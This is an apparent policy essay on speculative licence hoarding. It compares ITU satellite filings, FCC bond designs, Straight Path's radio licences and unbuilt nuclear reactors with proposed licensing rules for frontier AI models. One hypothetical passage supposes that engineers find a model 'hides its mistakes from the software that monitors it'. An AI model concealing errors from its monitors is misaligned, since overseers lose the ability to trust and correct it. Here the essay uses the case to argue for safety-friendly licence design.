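In 1997 ITU members considered a refundable deposit but rejected it, fearing a precedent for charging countries to use spectrum. Instead, they required governments to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch company and give delivery and launch dates. These details are easy to supply, and the rule did not cover every band. By the end of 1999, according to Oberst, 1,352 cases were waiting for coordination, the stage at which governments settle interference between systems. That was almost double the number in January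 1998.

The ITU also began charging for filings, but only to recover its processing costs. Members regarded filing as a sovereign right, so they insisted that the fees should not be aimed at paper satellites. The average invoice rose from 1,445 Swiss francs in 2000 to 40,135 in 2003. Via Satellite (2003) reported that some governments rushed to file before the fees began, but requests fell markedly in 2002 and the delay shrank from 154 weeks to 129. Sung attributes some of the improvement to extra staff and automation, and a slump in the telecoms industry may also have helped. Even so, the fees probably discouraged paper satellites more than the paperwork that members had designed to do so.

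### Milestones for constellations

Companies later began to plan constellations, groups of hundreds or thousands of satellites in lower orbits. Under the ITU's rules, an operator has seven years from filing to bring its frequencies into use, which it can do with a single satellite. In 2019 ITU members added milestones for constellations in certain bands. According to the ITU, the operator must deploy 10 per cent of its satellites within two years of the end of the seven-year period, 50 per cent within five and all of them within seven. Hill's *No more room in space?* notes that an operator can therefore hold spectrum for up to 14 years before it has to finish its constellation.

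Filings did not fall after members adopted the milestones. In *One million (paper) satellites*, Falle, Wright and colleagues counted filings for more than one million satellites between 2017 and 2022. Members adopted the milestones about halfway through that period, and more than 900,000 of the satellites were in filings made afterwards. Even larger plans followed, some of them filed with the FCC.

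| Filing | Date | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, to the ITU | September 2021 | 337,320 |
| France, to the ITU | June 2023 | 116,640 |
| China, to the ITU | December 2025 | About 203,000 |
| SpaceX, to the FCC, for data centres in orbit | January 2026 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| SpaceX, to the FCC, for internet service | July 2026 | 100,000 |

Falle and colleagues describe the Rwandan and French filings, and Hill describes the Chinese ones. The SpaceX figures come from an FCC public notice (2026) and Jewett's *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation* (2026). By July 2026, companies had proposed more than 1.7 million satellites to the FCC alone, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* (2026).

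This rise does not prove that the milestones had no effect. SpaceX had shown that huge constellations were possible, which gave others more reason to file, and Rwanda's filing alone accounts for about a third of the 2017–2022 total. Some large filings are sincere, but Rwanda's constellation had no satellites in orbit when Hill wrote, and the two largest Chinese systems reached the ITU a day before the institute behind them was registered. An expert quoted by Space Daily said that not all of China's satellites would necessarily fly but that the filings gave room for future growth, which makes them in effect options.

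The penalties help explain why the milestones deterred so little. An operator that misses the first milestone keeps the right to ten times as many satellites as it has deployed. If it misses the second, it keeps twice as many, and if it misses the last, it keeps only what it has deployed. Suppose an operator wants 1,000 satellites but files for 10,000. It has 100 in orbit at the first milestone, 500 at the second and 1,000 at the third. Each time, the ITU limits its claim to the 1,000 it wanted. The operator loses none of the satellites it wanted under the milestone rule, and it holds a claim to all 10,000 for the first nine years.

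An ITU table last updated in April 2025 shows how few satellites it takes to keep a claim. One French filing for 5,538 satellites had passed its first test, at the seven-year limit, with one satellite. Of the 12 entries judged against the 10 per cent milestone, seven had met it, some narrowly. One Norwegian filing met it with 442 satellites out of 4,408.

### Three versions of the American bond

The United States also requires a satellite company to post a bond, which it forfeits if it gives up its licence too early or misses certain milestones. The FCC has tried three designs of this bond for constellations.

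| Rule | Size of bond | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 2014 | $5 million, falling in steps | Milestones the company has met |
| Its replacement | $1 million, rising to $5 million over six years | Time since the licence was granted |
| Adopted in July 2026 | $10 million, falling to zero | Share of satellites deployed |

The first two versions appear in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Posting of bonds* (2014) and *Surety bonds*. A company that fails to post the bond loses its licence automatically. In July 2025 the FCC refused to waive the bond for a start-up at the centre of an alleged $250 million fraud (Foretek, 2025, *FCC Won't Waive Surety Bond For NGSO Satellites*).

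A rising bond should encourage a company to give up its approval early if its plans fail, because it owes more the longer it waits. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) concludes from experience that the rising bond did not do this particularly well, and that its low starting price made speculative applications easier. The new bond makes entry expensive, but a company that has launched nothing owes $10 million whether it gives up its approval in the first year or the fifth. Its only reasons to do so sooner are the FCC's yearly fees and the cost of the bond itself.

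The new design penalises inflated requests, because the bond reaches zero only when the company has deployed 90 per cent of the satellites it asked for. An operator licensed for 10,000 that stopped at 1,000 would still have about $8.9 million at stake, whereas the ITU would only reduce its claim. But $8.9 million is a small sum for a large constellation. The FCC chose a flat amount to avoid discouraging big systems, after Amazon calculated that an earlier proposal would have required $135 million for 15,000 satellites.

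The bond is also optional, since it applies only to companies that join a processing round, a yearly filing window that gives its members priority over later rounds. These companies must deploy half their satellites within six years and the rest within nine. A company that misses the halfway mark moves to a later round instead of losing approval for its unlaunched satellites. The FCC reasoned that a company expecting to be limited to half a constellation might stop building altogether.

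Companies outside a round post no bond and have 14 years to finish. Viasat, a rival operator, objected that this would encourage inflated requests. The FCC replied that a system without priority is less able to hold up others, so companies have less to gain from hoarding.

SpaceX's plan for a million satellites tests that reasoning. The company had asked the FCC to review the system outside a round and exempt it from the milestones and the bond, according to MeriTalk's *FCC Weighs SpaceX Proposal for Orbital Data Centers*. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC approved the system on 25 November 2026 and required the first satellite by November 2033 and the last by November 2040. Those dates match the schedule for systems outside a round. To finish on time, SpaceX would have to launch about 71,000 satellites a year, compared with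 the 2,300 it launched in 2025.

### Token service

Licences for ground-based radio services often carry build-out duties, which require the holder to provide some service by a set date. These duties work badly when the minimum service is cheap to provide and the licence is valuable. In some high-frequency bands, the FCC accepted four fixed radio links per million people as enough. A company could keep a licence covering five million people by running 20 links, even if it had hardly any customers.

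Straight Path, an American company with hundreds of such licences, did not reliably manage even that. The FCC investigated after an anonymous report that the company had renewed licences by citing equipment that was not really in service. In January 2017 Straight Path agreed to pay $15 million, give up 196 licences and sell the rest, with a fifth of the proceeds going to the Treasury. Verizon, which wanted the frequencies for 5G phones, then bought the company for about $3.1 billion, so sitting on the licences was very profitable even after the penalties.

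A stricter duty would have been harder to evade, but it might have forced the company to build a network years before there was any demand for one.

### Reactors that nobody built

An unused licence does not prove that the application was speculative, as the American nuclear industry shows. Between 2007 and 2009, power companies applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for licences to build and run 28 reactors. The commission licensed 14, at eight sites. Only two of those had entered service by 2024, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

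The market had changed while the applications were under review. Natural gas cost nearly $9 per million British thermal units on average in 2008 and less than $3 in 2012, which made gas plants much cheaper to run. Demand for electricity also grew less than expected. In South Carolina, two utilities spent about $9 billion building a pair of reactors before abandoning them in 2017, which is far more than anyone would spend just to hold a place in line.

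The applicants' motives were mixed, though. They had to file by the end of 2008 to qualify for a share of a new tax credit, so some had reason to apply before they were sure. Several utilities said openly that they had not decided to build but wanted to keep the option. An applicant like that could be speculative, on the definition used here, and still be honest. Its licence would look the same in the records as that of a company that had intended to build until gas became cheap.

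A developer of frontier models may also sensibly drop its model if a rival releases a better and cheaper one the week before the approval arrives. A regulator that punished every unused approval would punish some companies for bad luck and give others a reason to release products they no longer believed in.

### What counts as using a model

For a training licence, use could mean starting the run. Use of a release licence is harder to define, because a company might offer the model to the public, to a few trusted partners or only to its own staff. If the law required "release" within 90 days, a developer could charge ten customers $10,000 a question and keep its approval, much as a radio company could keep a licence with 20 links. If the law required 10,000 users, officials would be ordering a company to sell a product it might have good reason to withhold.

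Suppose an approval lapses unless the company releases the model within 90 days. On day 80, its engineers find that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from the software that monitors it, and they want two months to investigate. The approval would lapse during the investigation, and the company would then need a new review, which takes another two months. If each month of delay costs the company $20 million, the expiry rule adds $40 million to the cost of investigating.

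A duty to build a radio mast does not carry the same danger, because if the mast is useless, most of the loss falls on the company that built it. A model can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published. Satellites fall somewhere in between, because a launch made only to keep a licence still adds to orbital traffic. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports concerns from the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society about collisions, the effects of re-entry on the atmosphere and interference with astronomy.

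A use-it-or-lose-it rule also has less benefit for models than for radio, where revoking an idle licence lets someone else use the frequency. Revoking an idle model approval frees nothing, because the reviewers have already done the work and the approval was not blocking anyone. A release licence should therefore have no deployment milestone.

Deposits can create the same pressure, because a developer that would lose $100 million by not using its approval has a financial reason to release the model. The regulator should return the deposit once the review is complete, whether or not the developer releases the model. That would make the deposit less effective at deterring speculators, but release licences will probably attract few of them anyway.

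The case for milestones is much stronger if the law caps the country's total training compute, because a share that one developer leaves unused then keeps a rival from training. A developer could have 90 days to start its run or return its share. The regulator could also charge for inflated requests, which is the better feature of the new satellite bond. A company that reserved 3 × 10²⁶ operations and used only 10²⁶ would lose two thirds of its deposit. The rule would need an exception for runs that a developer stops because of a worrying test result, since the risk of losing its deposit would otherwise give it a reason to continue.

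### Expiry, re-testing, transfer and surrender

Four other rules could limit what a company gains by holding an approval it may not use.

| Rule | Effect on speculative filing | Pressure to release |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Discourages it, since a doubtful project has less time to succeed | Strong as the date approaches |
| Re-testing before a late release | Discourages it slightly | Weak |
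| No transfer except with the whole business | Removes most of the resale value | Little |
| Free surrender | Encourages it slightly | None |

Giving every approval a short expiry would create a lot of work. Suppose developers release 20 models a year and keep each in use for two years. If approvals lasted six months, each model would need three renewals, or 60 a year across all models. If each renewal took 30 reviewer-weeks, the same as a first review, renewals would take 1,800 reviewer-weeks a year on top of the 600 for new models. A re-test limited to what had changed, such as new ways around the model's safeguards, might take five reviewer-weeks, which would reduce the yearly total for renewals to 300.

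Re-testing also suits an approved model that the developer has not yet released. The regulator could require a re-test if more than 60 days had passed since the original tests. If the re-test took ten days, missing the deadline would cost the developer about $6.7 million, compared with $40 million for a new two-month review. The developer would then have much less reason to rush a release. But the regulator would have to keep some reviewers free for re-tests, or the delays would lengthen again.

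In 2026, by contrast, the FCC set a standard satellite licence term of 20 years, up from 15 for most satellites, partly because it expects yearly fees to persuade companies to give up licences they no longer need. A similar fee could work for AI if developers owed it whether or not they had released the model. They would then have a reason to give up an approval they no longer wanted, but no extra reason to release the model.

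When a developer surrenders an approval at no extra charge, the reviewers' time is lost and the developer has paid only the ordinary review fee. That loss is worth accepting for a finished model, because the alternative is to charge a company for deciding, after a full review, that it would be wiser not to go ahead.

A ban on selling approvals separately from the business that holds them would serve a safety purpose as well as discourage speculation. Reviewers approve a model partly because of how its developer guards the weights and watches for misuse, and a buyer of the approval alone might do neither. If the whole business is sold, the staff and procedures can move with the model, though the regulator should still check the new owner. A failing start-up could therefore still recover some of its investment by selling the whole business.

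Speculators could get around the ban by setting up a company for each application and selling the company, as some winners of the cellular lotteries in effect did. The regulator could treat a change of ownership within a year of filing as a new application unless the company had a trained model and its own technical staff. A shell company needs only a plan to apply for a training licence, so the regulator might have to refuse such transfers altogether for those licences.

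Lawmakers would also have to decide what to do about models already on the market when licensing began. Pulling them all until reviewers had caught up would create a huge backlog on the first day. Exempting them permanently would encourage developers to release as many models as possible beforehand, just as governments rushed filings to the ITU before its fees took effect. If a law took 18 months to apply, as most of the SAFE draft would, developers would have plenty of time to do this. Existing models could instead skip the first review but still face later re-testing, starting with the most capable. A developer that rushed out a model before the deadline would then gain only a few months.
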